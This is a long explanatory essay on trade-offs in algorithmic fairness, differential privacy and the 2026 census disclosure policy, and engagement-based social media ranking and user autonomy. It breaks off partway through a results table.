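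### Calibrated scores with equal errors

The theorem concerns a single score, whereas a court or a bank usually has both a score and a decision based on it. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the decision. Their method works because a calibrated score does not have to be equally precise in the two groups. For one threshold to work for everybody, the share of people who reoffend in each group must be at or above the threshold among those flagged and below it among those not flagged.

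In the example, a threshold of 0.4 makes this possible. The program keeps its decisions about group A but makes less accurate ones about group B, where it wrongly flags 160 people and still correctly flags 120. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. In group B, 43% of flagged people and 11% of unflagged people reoffend, so the program gives them scores of 0.43 and 0.11. The scores are calibrated, and the same threshold applies to both groups. The theorem still holds, because the average scores of people who will not reoffend still differ between the groups.

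With the new error rates, a flag means a 75% risk in group A but a 43% risk in group B. If the program has no information about the people in group B beyond its original flags, it can reach these rates only by choosing people at random, clearing about 17 of those it had flagged and flagging about 137 of those it had not. Nobody in group A benefits. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, likewise reports cases where constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

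Whether a solution exists also depends on the threshold. There is none at 0.5, because group B's true positive rate would have to be at least four times its false positive rate. Equal error rates would require the same ratio for group A, but the program's information about that group allows a ratof three at most. Better information about group A would help, and Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar show in general that more informative data make calibration and equal error rates easier to combine. Applied to the COMPAS scores with a threshold of 0.54, their method removed the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. It is still an open question whether a defendant should accept a calibrated score that is partly random.

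### Is calibration a requirement of fairness?

Some philosophers argue that only one of the definitions matters morally, which would end the conflict. Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, cites Brian Hedden as defending calibration, and Deborah Hellman and David Gray Grant as defending criteria based on error rates. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how the score is used. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which, on the definition they adopt, usually involves a practice that leaves a socially recognised group worse off than others.

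The first case is a film recommender. Ann and Bob each receive a score that they take to be their probability of enjoying a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1 to them, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and staying away is worth 0, so they should watch whenever the probability is above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, Bob will watch films he should have skipped and miss others he would have liked, and men as a group will be worse off. Equal error rates would not protect them, because some mistakes are worse than others. Watching a film with a 10% chance of pleasing is worth −0.8 on average, while watching one with a 40% chance is worth −0.2.

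The second case is a judge deciding on parole. Loi and Heitz suppose that the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. They argue that neither group is worse off if, among people who would not have reoffended, the same share of men and women are kept in prison. On this view, a lack of calibration is not discrimination, even though "high risk" means something different for each group.

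The film case is convincing, but the parole case is more limited because it is the label "high risk" that lacks calibration, while the score behind it may be calibrated throughout. Loi and Heitz reply that the label determines a prisoner's fate, which is reasonable but leaves open whether an uncalibrated score would be harmless. They also acknowledge that the result depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend. Across whole groups, equal error rates can mean unequal harm. After the adjustment to the two-group example, the program wrongly flags 10% of everyone in group A and 16% of everyone in group B, the group with less crime.

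### Fairness and accuracy

Definitions of fairness would conflict even if nobody cared about accuracy. A program that gave all 2,000 people a score of 0.35 would give both groups the same average score and selection rate, but the score would be too low for group A and too high for group B. This conflict is separate from the question of how much accuracy a system loses by meeting one chosen definition.

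Champion explains that the most accurate predictions for a whole population will not usually equalise error rates or selection rates between groups with different base rates, so requiring equality makes the predictions less accurate. Requiring calibration generally does not reduce accuracy, though it can if the law forbids the program to use group membership. In a lending experiment, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar required that people who would pay their bills have the same chance of a loan whether or not they had education beyond secondary school. This raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Deleting sensitive information from the data, a common alternative, raised the loss to 0.591 and made creditworthy applicants in both groups less likely to get a loan.

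Elzayn and Goldin argue that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no predictions, since a smaller error means less total unfairness. On the COMPAS data, standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and where they made predictions less accurate, they also increased total unfairness. This does not contradict Champion, because total unfairness can fall while the one kind that a designer has decided to reduce rises.

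Several recent papers argue that choosing a fairer model often sacrifices little accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes research on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can predict the same outcome about equally well. If those models differ in how they treat groups, a company can choose a fairer one with little or no loss of accuracy. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) tested this by repeatedly training models on the same tasks. For almost every combination of model type and dataset, the best and worst models differed in accuracy by less than 5%, while their disparate impact, a measure of unequal outcomes between groups, varied much more. The main exception was one type of model on mortgage data, where choosing the least disparate version might reduce accuracy by about 5%. The study notes that commercial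 lenders often have far larger datasets, so the spread among their models may differ. Who must look for the fairer model is partly a legal question. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites an argument that this duty should fall on the company, not the person suing it.

De Unánue and Sobrino extend the argument beyond the model. An institution can also change which people it assesses, what data it collects, how it fills gaps in the data and how often it retrains the program. They cite a series of public-policy projects in which Kit Rodolfa and colleagues found that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was often negligible. They think the trade-off looks inevitable only to people who examine one model at a time. In the feed example's terms, such a system was at D and could move to B. This is good evidence about those projects, but it does not establish that a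 system already on the frontier can become fairer without losing accuracy. *The Pokémon Theorem* derives such a frontier for features from which designers have removed some of the information about group membership. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness a designer has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

Base rates can change in response to how decisions are made. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) discusses a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues about people who decide whether to obey a rule partly based on how the program will classify them. If the evidence about people's conduct is equally informative for both groups, the classification rule that minimises crime also gives both groups equal error rates. The result doesn't reconcile equal errors with equal precision, and it would have little bearing on a medical test, since patients cannot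 choose whether to be ill.

Champion concludes that fairness almost always involves several objectives. Accuracy competes with fairness, definitions of fairness compete with one another, and a rule that equalises outcomes between men and women may do so at the expense of a smaller group of men or women. Designers can set weights or constraints in advance, or they can map the frontier before choosing, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend. Champion argues that both methods reliably find points on the frontier. In one comparison on income data, each method found better compromises than the other on some parts of the frontier. Setting priorities in advance takes less computing when the designer already knows which compromise to aim for, while mapping the frontier gives finer control and is easier to update as new data arrive.

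For a decision-maker with no precise preferences, Champion suggests looking for a "knee" in the frontier, a point beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. In a parole system, this might be the point beyond which preventing one more wrongful detention means releasing many more people who will reoffend. A court that considers wrongful detention especially serious could still have good reason to go past that point.

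## What does privacy cost, and who pays for it?

Calculating the fairness measures above requires records showing which group each person belongs to and whether they reoffended or repaid a loan. These people have an interest in keeping their records private. An organisation can protect their privacy by making its published figures or its predictions less precise, but the same protection usually reduces accuracy more for a small group than for a large one.

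### Limiting what one record can change

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, explains why no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose a survey finds that 99 of 100 people in Alice's postcode smoke. Anyone who knows where Alice lives can then infer that she probably smokes, even if she refused to take part.

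Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, has a more modest aim. It limits how much one person's own record can change what an organisation publishes. Let *M* be a publishing procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra person. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

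Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

In other words, adding or removing Alice's record can make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. A common looser version adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side, which allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

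As Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, nothing anyone does with the results afterwards can weaken the definition's guarantee. Privacy budgets also add up, so an office that publishes ten tables from the same records, each with an epsilon of 0.1, has a total epsilon of at most 1.

### The error in a small count

Suppose a statistics office wants to publish how many people in a town speak a certain language. One person can change this count by at most 1. The office can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding to the count a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at *x* is *e*^(−|*x*|/*b*)/(2*b*), with *b* = 1/ε. When ε is 0.1, *b* is 10.

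To see why this works, suppose the office publishes 60. If the true count is 50, the noise must have been 10, which has a density of *e*^(−1)/20. If the true count is 51, the noise must have been 9, with a density of *e*^(−0.9)/20. The second density is *e*^0.1 times the first, which is the most the definition allows. For any other published number, the two densities differ by the same factor or less.

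The average size of the noise is also *b*, so the average error is 10 people. The noise is the same for large and small groups, because one person can change either count by the same amount.

| Epsilon | Average error | Share of a group of 50 | Share of a group of 5,000 | Highest certainty about Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 200% | 2% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20% | 0.2% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 0.02% | 73.1% |

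The last column shows how high an observer's estimate of the chance that Alice is in the data could rise after seeing the published count, starting from 50%. Lowering epsilon from 1 to 0.1 reduces this maximum from 73.1% to 52.5% but raises the count's average error from 1 person to 10.

Everybody gets the same protection, but the relative error is 100 times as large for a town with 50 speakers as for one with 5,000. About one time in 20, the noise will exceed 30 people, so the office will report fewer than 20 speakers or more than 80 in the smaller town. If the government funds language classes by the number of speakers, that town could by chance lose most of its funding. The same error would barely change the larger town's funding.

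### Clipping and noise

Companies can also train predictive models under a differential privacy guarantee. In ordinary training, a model learns in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient for each record in a batch, which is the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's prediction for that record. It then changes the model by the average of these gradients. Records that the model predicts badly tend to have larger gradients and therefore more influence, which helps the model learn about people unlike the majority.

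The standard private method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It clips the gradients, shrinking any longer than a limit *C* to length *C*, because no fixed amount of noise could hide a record with unlimited influence. It then adds random noise in proportion to *C*.

In an invented example, a batch contains 95 records from a large group, each with a gradient of 1, and 5 from a small group that the model predicts badly, each with a gradient of 10 in the opposite direction. In ordinary training, the large group's total pull on the model is 95 and the small group's is 50, about a third of all the pull. Clipping each gradient to a maximum size *C* of 1 leaves the large group's pull at 95 but reduces the small group's to 5. Noise with a typical size of 2 is then 2% of the large group's pull and 40% of the small group's.

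In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that private training reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. In one experiment, a gender classifier was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. Cresswell attributes such gaps mainly to clipping. The effect can still be severe with current methods. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026), some groups kept acceptable accuracy under differential privacy, while predictions for others, often under-represented ones, became little better than guesses.

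### Must a private model be less fair?

Cummings and colleagues proved in 2019 that no differentially private training method can be exactly fair and also have more than trivial accuracy (cited in Nichani, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*).

By the inequality above, a private method that has some chance of producing a particular model from one dataset must also have some chance of producing it from any dataset with one record more or fewer, because *e*^ε times zero is zero. We can turn any dataset into any other by adding or removing one record at a time, so the method could produce that model from any data. If fairness means equal false negative rates, any model that flags some people and not others is unfair on some dataset, for example one where it flags everyone with the outcome in one group and no one with the outcome in the other. A private method that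 is guaranteed to be exactly fair on every dataset can therefore produce only models that treat everyone alike, such as one that flags nobody.

This argument applies only to exact fairness, and Cummings and colleagues also gave a private method that is approximately fair. Mangold and colleagues (2023) then put a limit on how much privacy can harm fairness. In Nichani and colleagues' summary, the difference in fairness between a private model and its non-private counterpart shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training records, so a limit of 10 percentage points for 1,000 records would fall to 1 point for 10,000. This is reassuring for a bank with millions of customers, but it covers only the unfairness that privacy adds, and the non-private model may already be unfair. More data may also help less when many groups are rare. Sanyal and colleagues (2022) found that enforcing both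 strict privacy and fairness on such data makes predictions less accurate.

Nichani and colleagues prove that the direction of the effect depends on the data. For each of two groups, they measure how easily a model can tell people with the outcome from people without it. In their simplest case, this separability is *d*²/(8*v*), where *d* is the distance between the averages of the two kinds of people and *v* is the variance within each kind. Adding noise to the data for privacy increases *v* by the same amount in both groups. The table applies their formula to two of their examples, with noise that adds 1 to the variance.

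| | Group P | Group Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, no noise | 5.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| First example, with noise | 4.9 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Second example, no noise | 0.42 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Second example, with noise | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

In the first example, group Q is already harder to predict and its data have a small variance, so the noise harms it more and the gap triples. In the second, the gap almost disappears because predictions become much worse for group Q and slightly worse for group P. Nichani and colleagues describe such cases as privacy helping fairness, and they found that noise sometimes gave a fairer result for the same accuracy. But philosophers call it levelling down when a gap narrows only because people become worse off, and many doubt that this is an improvement when nobody benefits.

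### What fairness costs in privacy

Testing for fairness can also reduce privacy. A lender that does not know its customers' race cannot check whether its error rates differ by race. It would have to collect and store that information, which could then leak. Cresswell notes that the attributes fairness tests require, such as age, gender and race, are often the ones people most want to protect.

Correcting unfairness can create a further privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, an outsider studies a model's predictions to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on patients with a certain illness, a successful attack reveals that the person had the illness. Such attacks work because models tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. Fair training methods often make a model give more weight to under-represented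 groups, and according to Cresswell this leads it to memorise their records more strongly. These methods can protect against standard attacks, because they make the model behave more similarly towards different groups, but they make it more vulnerable to attacks that take group membership into account.

Removing the vulnerable people from the training data does not solve the problem, because another group then becomes the most vulnerable. It would also leave the model with no data about the people removed.

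To examine how general the risk is, Suleymanov and colleagues tested five methods for making models fairer on ten variants of six datasets and measured how well three kinds of attack worked on each group. The fairness methods did not consistently increase the risk. Their effect varied with the type of model, the size of the group and the method, and the researchers conclude that fairness and privacy are not inherently in conflict. An average over everyone could hide a group whose risk had risen, so a designer would need to measure the risk for each group.

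### Setting epsilon for the 2020 census

The United States census is the largest public test of these ideas. Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep each person's answers confidential, while states use its tables to draw voting districts and governments use them to distribute money.

Publishing only summary statistics does not guarantee confidentiality. Suppose the tables show that three people live on a block, with a mean age of 40, a median age of 30 and a maximum age of 80. The ages must add up to 120, so the third person is 10. With enough tables, a computer can try to reconstruct individual records this way for a whole country.

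From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, according to the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. In an example from Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (2026), a block has one Asian American household, which the Bureau might exchange with a household in the next block that differs only in race. The town's totals stay the same, but the figures for both blocks become wrong. The Bureau did not reveal how often it swapped households.

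Tests on the 2010 data convinced the Bureau that swapping was unsafe. Desfontaines writes that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that prevented reconstruction. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper questioned these tests in 2022, arguing that the Bureau had not compared its results with random guessing and that chance would account for most of the matches it had reported.

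Once the Bureau had decided to use differential privacy, it had to choose epsilon. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, and the economist Ian Schmutte had proposed a rule in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019). They treat the choice as a problem of allocating a scarce resource. Under their rule, an agency should increase privacy until the value of the accuracy that a little more privacy would sacrifice equals the value people place on that extra privacy.

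To choose epsilon, an agency would need to put a price on both error and lost privacy. Suppose, as an invented example, that misdirected spending costs society $1,000 for each person of average error in a count, and that lost privacy costs $100,000 for each unit of epsilon. With Laplace noise the average error is 1/ε, so the total cost is 1,000/ε + 100,000ε. This is lowest when 1,000/ε² = 100,000, which gives an epsilon of 0.1, with error and lost privacy costing $10,000 each. If people valued privacy at a quarter as much, the best epsilon would be 0.2. The calculation is simple once the two prices are known, but Abowd and Schmutte acknowledged that economists knew too little about how much people would pay for either privacy or accuracy. The total also doesn't show who bears the cost, since the same $10,000 of error could fall on one small town or be spread over a state.

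The Bureau instead made its decision after public consultation. It applied the new method to the 2010 census, released the results as demonstration data, and invited comments. The April 2021 version had a total epsilon of 12.2. Users wanted more accuracy, and in June the Bureau raised the total to 19.61 for the tables used to draw voting districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. It treated state populations, which determine seats in the House of Representatives, as a constraint and published them without noise.

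An epsilon of 17.14 is a weak guarantee if taken literally, because *e*^17.14 is about 28 million. But the actual risk may be far smaller, because the budget is an upper limit on what a person's record could reveal and covered many tables, from the whole country down to single blocks. Desfontaines says the Bureau chose its settings to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to achieve a strong provable guarantee.

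People who thought the data too noisy objected more loudly. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, and federal judges declined to block it. Quinterno reports that concern was greatest among technical experts and people who study small places and populations, where one would expect concern because the same amount of noise distorts a count of 50 proportionally more than a large count. Desfontaines adds that the figures had become less accurate, but that their errors had also become much more visible. Demographers had used altered data for decades without being told how large the alterations were, and now they could no longer ignore the alterations.

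### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise infusion. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) covers every statistical product that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. It makes coarsening the preferred way to protect confidentiality, allows suppression as a last resort, and states that "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product".

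Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers, grouping ages into ranges or merging towns into counties. Suppression means leaving figures out, and hiding one figure often requires hiding a second. If a town of 120 people has groups of 60, 40, 17 and 3, and the Bureau leaves out only the 3, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other groups from the total. The ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, because the Bureau counts all three as noise.

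The order names accurate and objective information as a primary objective, but Quinterno notes that it gives no reason for the change. Officials have given reasons in public remarks, saying that noise erodes trust in statistics because advanced methods are hard to explain. They also said that accuracy, confidentiality and detail compete, that balancing them is a policy decision, and that the Department puts accuracy first even if it can then publish less about small places. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) presents the change as a positive response to worries that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters also find the older methods more transparent.

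These are reasonable concerns. A town councillor can understand "we combined your town with its neighbours" more easily than a probability distribution, and someone who sees an obviously wrong population figure may stop trusting the rest of the table.

Critics reply that the Department has considered only part of accuracy. Suppose a county has ten towns and 500 speakers of a language, and the Bureau publishes only the exact county total. A planner who knows nothing else will assume 50 speakers in each town. If one town has 140 and the other nine have 40 each, the planner is wrong by an average of 18 people per town. Separate counts for each town, with Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1, would be wrong by an average of 10. If the towns were nearly alike, the county total would give the more accurate estimates. Coarsening therefore loses the most accuracy where places differ from their neighbours,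 and those differences are often what a local planner needs to know about.

The Population Association of America and four other research and data associations predicted in the *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data or both. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order would bring practice closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has said, and shown with simulated attacks, are insufficient. The legal duty of confidentiality has not changed, so if the Bureau takes that duty as seriously as before, it will have to remove enough detail to make up for the missing noise.

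The procedure has also drawn criticism. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect at once, without public comment, and overrode the technical expertise of the statistical agencies. According to Quinterno, the Department considers this a policy choice it could make internally. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the policy had enough technical evidence behind it and whether the Department had properly consulted experts. Some critics suspect a political motive. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that right-wing groups had long campaigned against these methods, but Bureau officials deny that the change had political objectives.

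### Effects up to December 2026

The first clear effect came on 4 August, when the Bureau indefinitely postponed the American Community Survey, its yearly source of local figures on income, housing, education and health insurance. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the postponement a direct result of the order in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The Bureau released the one-year estimates on 29 October. The Census State Data Centers (2026), state offices that help people use the Bureau's figures, described them as the first data from the survey under the new policy.

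That release is a weak test for small places because the main one-year estimates cover places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set covers those with at least 20,000 (Census Bureau, 2026). The five-year estimates cover places of every size. They normally appear in December, but on 4 December the Census Bureau said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. Quinterno expects them to mix data protected under the old and new standards, which could make them less accurate and harder to use.

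At a statistics conference in early August, officials said the Bureau would no longer be able to publish some data it had released before, according to notes that attendees gave to Talking Points Memo. One official remarked that small populations have been the hardest to protect and that disclosure avoidance has also hurt them most. That harm is a fair criticism of noise, but coarsening causes it too. Quinterno points out that in North Carolina, 21% of counties have fewer than 20,000 people and 59% of incorporated municipalities have at most 2,500. Without detailed figures, officials in such places cannot calculate cancer rates or map vacant homes.

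The effects will vary in size. The Bureau says most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression and will not change. The order does not affect data already published, and outside researchers working with confidential records in the Bureau's secure centres may still use other methods in their own reports. The survey will move to the new rules gradually, completing the transition by 2029. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

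That census may no longer need a way to protect data on small racial groups. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports a proposal to remove the questions on race and ethnicity. The census would then have no racial or ethnic data to leak, but anyone who wanted to check whether a policy treated racial groups fairly would lose the census figures they needed.

### A trade-off stated as a number

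Because the Bureau published epsilon, users could argue about its decision. They could calculate how much error a setting would cause, and after they complained that it was too much, the Bureau raised epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61. They could not do this with swapping, because they did not know how much data the Bureau swapped. The openness also hurt the Bureau politically. It had always sacrificed some accuracy for privacy, but once it published the amount, people could hold it responsible for every implausible figure.

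Epsilon is also a poor summary of what people care about. An epsilon of 17.14 may go with a high or a low risk that somebody will identify Alice, depending on how the Bureau spread the privacy budget and what else an attacker knows. A single epsilon also doesn't show which groups get the less accurate figures. The same value means a 20% error for one group and a 0.2% error for another, so anyone judging the setting would also need to see errors by group size.

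The dispute over the order is partly about whether to change epsilon or stop adding noise altogether. Anyone who agrees with Ruggles and Van Riper that the Bureau exaggerated the danger of reconstruction has good reason to want a larger epsilon, which would reduce the noise in every table and still let the Bureau use noise where it worked best. A ban makes sense only if noise is objectionable in itself. For a given level of confidentiality, a ban cannot increase the accurate detail the Bureau can publish, because the Bureau could already publish coarser tables instead. The ban's defenders therefore rely mainly on trust, which is an additional objective. The Department's order cites no evidence on whether people trust coarser tables more.

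In the terms used earlier, the Department replaced a weight with a constraint, and the implied rate of exchange is how much local detail the country gives up to eliminate noise. The Department has not published an estimate of this loss, which would be harder to calculate than the error from a known epsilon because it depends on how people would have used tables that no longer exist.

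## Does maximising engagement override what users want for themselves?

Social media companies record what each person does to predict what they will do next. Their ranking programs mostly maximise engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post. Defenders of maximising engagement say that it gives people what they choose, and critics say that it exploits their weaknesses. Both can be right, because people can be in charge of their choices in one sense and not in another.

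### Three notions of autonomy

Suppose Maya opens an app to see what her friends are doing and spends forty minutes reading political arguments. She could have closed the app at any time. If autonomy means getting what one chooses, the app has respected hers.

Autonomy may instead mean getting what one would endorse on reflection. If Maya says the next morning that she would rather have seen her friends' posts, the app gave her what she chose but not what she endorses. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and preferences people report "stated". A stated preference is usually better evidence of what someone endorses, though people can answer surveys carelessly or give the answer that sounds respectable.

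On another view, it also matters how people came to have their preferences. Suppose that after a year Maya enjoys the quarrels and says she is glad to see them. If she acquired this taste because a program kept showing her posts that exploited her anger, she did not form it freely, even though she now endorses it. Influence is manipulation, roughly, when it bypasses a person's judgement. A good teacher also changes what pupils like, but does so by engaging their judgement.

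Engagement ranking can respect choice and still fail on both other counts, because it records a person's reaction but not whether they were glad to have it. Suppose a program scores each post by its expected likes plus ten times its expected replies (the numbers are invented). A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like from Maya and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3. An insult to her political party has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.65 and goes first. If she replies, the program will predict more replies and show her more insults. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes such a loop on X (formerly Twitter), where replies count for much more than likes although they make up less than 7% of interactions.

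### What users click on and what they say they want

To test whether stated and revealed preferences differ, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each tweet came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

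In an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reported that users liked the program's selection slightly better overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers typically vary). But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the political tweets the program chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Reading the program's selection also made users feel worse about their political opponents.

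The program matched users' stated preferences only very slightly better, yet Twitter's own experiments had found a large increase in the time people spent. Much of that extra time apparently went on things people did not especially want to see, though it would be wrong to say that they disliked what the program gave them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's selection, but mainly because it left out tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Choosing tweets by what users say they want may therefore show them less from people who disagree with them.

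This conflict was partly avoidable. Users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed satisfied stated preferences just as well, contained much less divisive material and no longer excluded opponents. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might do better.

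### When the feed changes the preferences

Stated preferences give a designer a target only if they stay put. Suppose Maya rates two feeds out of ten, and that two months of political argument would change her tastes:

| | Friends' news | Political argument |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings now | 6 | 4 |
| Her ratings after two months of friends' news | 6 | 4 |
| Her ratings after two months of political argument | 3 | 8 |

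By her present ratings, Maya should get friends' news. But if she gets political argument, she will end up preferring it by 8 to 3, and she will be more satisfied than friends' news would have made her. An instruction to satisfy Maya's preferences does not determine which feed to show, because she would end up preferring whichever one she got. A program that maximises her satisfaction in two months' time would choose political argument, and in general this objective rewards turning users into people who are easy to please. The designer could reasonably ask Maya now which tastes she would like to have later, but following her answer would give her present self authority over her future self, which the ratings do not justify.

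In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that real feeds do something like this. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people, about three quarters of whom had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

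Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

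The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people newly exposed to it began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which contain only posts from accounts they follow, then had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the algorithm did not change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they presumably kept seeing much of the content it had led them to.

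This complicates Milli and colleagues' comparison, which treats the accounts people follow as deliberate choices. If an algorithm helped to produce those choices, a chronological feed does not show what people wanted before the algorithm influenced them.

The explanation is still partly conjecture. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off, and people who had picked the chronological feed may have differed from the rest, perhaps in wanting more control. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of them. A change of opinion also does not establish manipulation, since some users may have met arguments they would accept on reflection. And feeds do not always change attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 election in which cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a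 third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network than X, lets outsiders build feeds, whereas researchers who experiment on X have to work with its existing algorithm. William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky to compare three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a feed that maximised engagement, a chronological feed, or a "diversified" feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post a great deal. They told participants that they might or might not notice a difference and should use Bluesky as normal, according to the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social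 norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026).

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users thought their network was more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. This matters for autonomy because people who misjudge what others accept are less well informed when they decide how to behave. However, the feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

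After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. At least on this measure, users did not have to give up enjoyment to avoid outrage. But Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is a short time to look for changes in behaviour.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A larger test covered three platforms at once. In Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a browser extension rearranged the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of volunteers in the United States between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, out of about 17,000 who installed it. They were randomly assigned to a control group or to one of five rankers, three of which had won a competition:

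- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and the like.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal doubting the case for immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value. It scored each post by the lower of the two parties' ratings, the same kind of rule that picks a compromise where a weighted sum picks an extreme.
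- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other party. The table gives effects on polarisation and on an index of users' experiences in standard deviations, and effects on time in minutes per day. A dagger marks results that would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the ranker had no effect.

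| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
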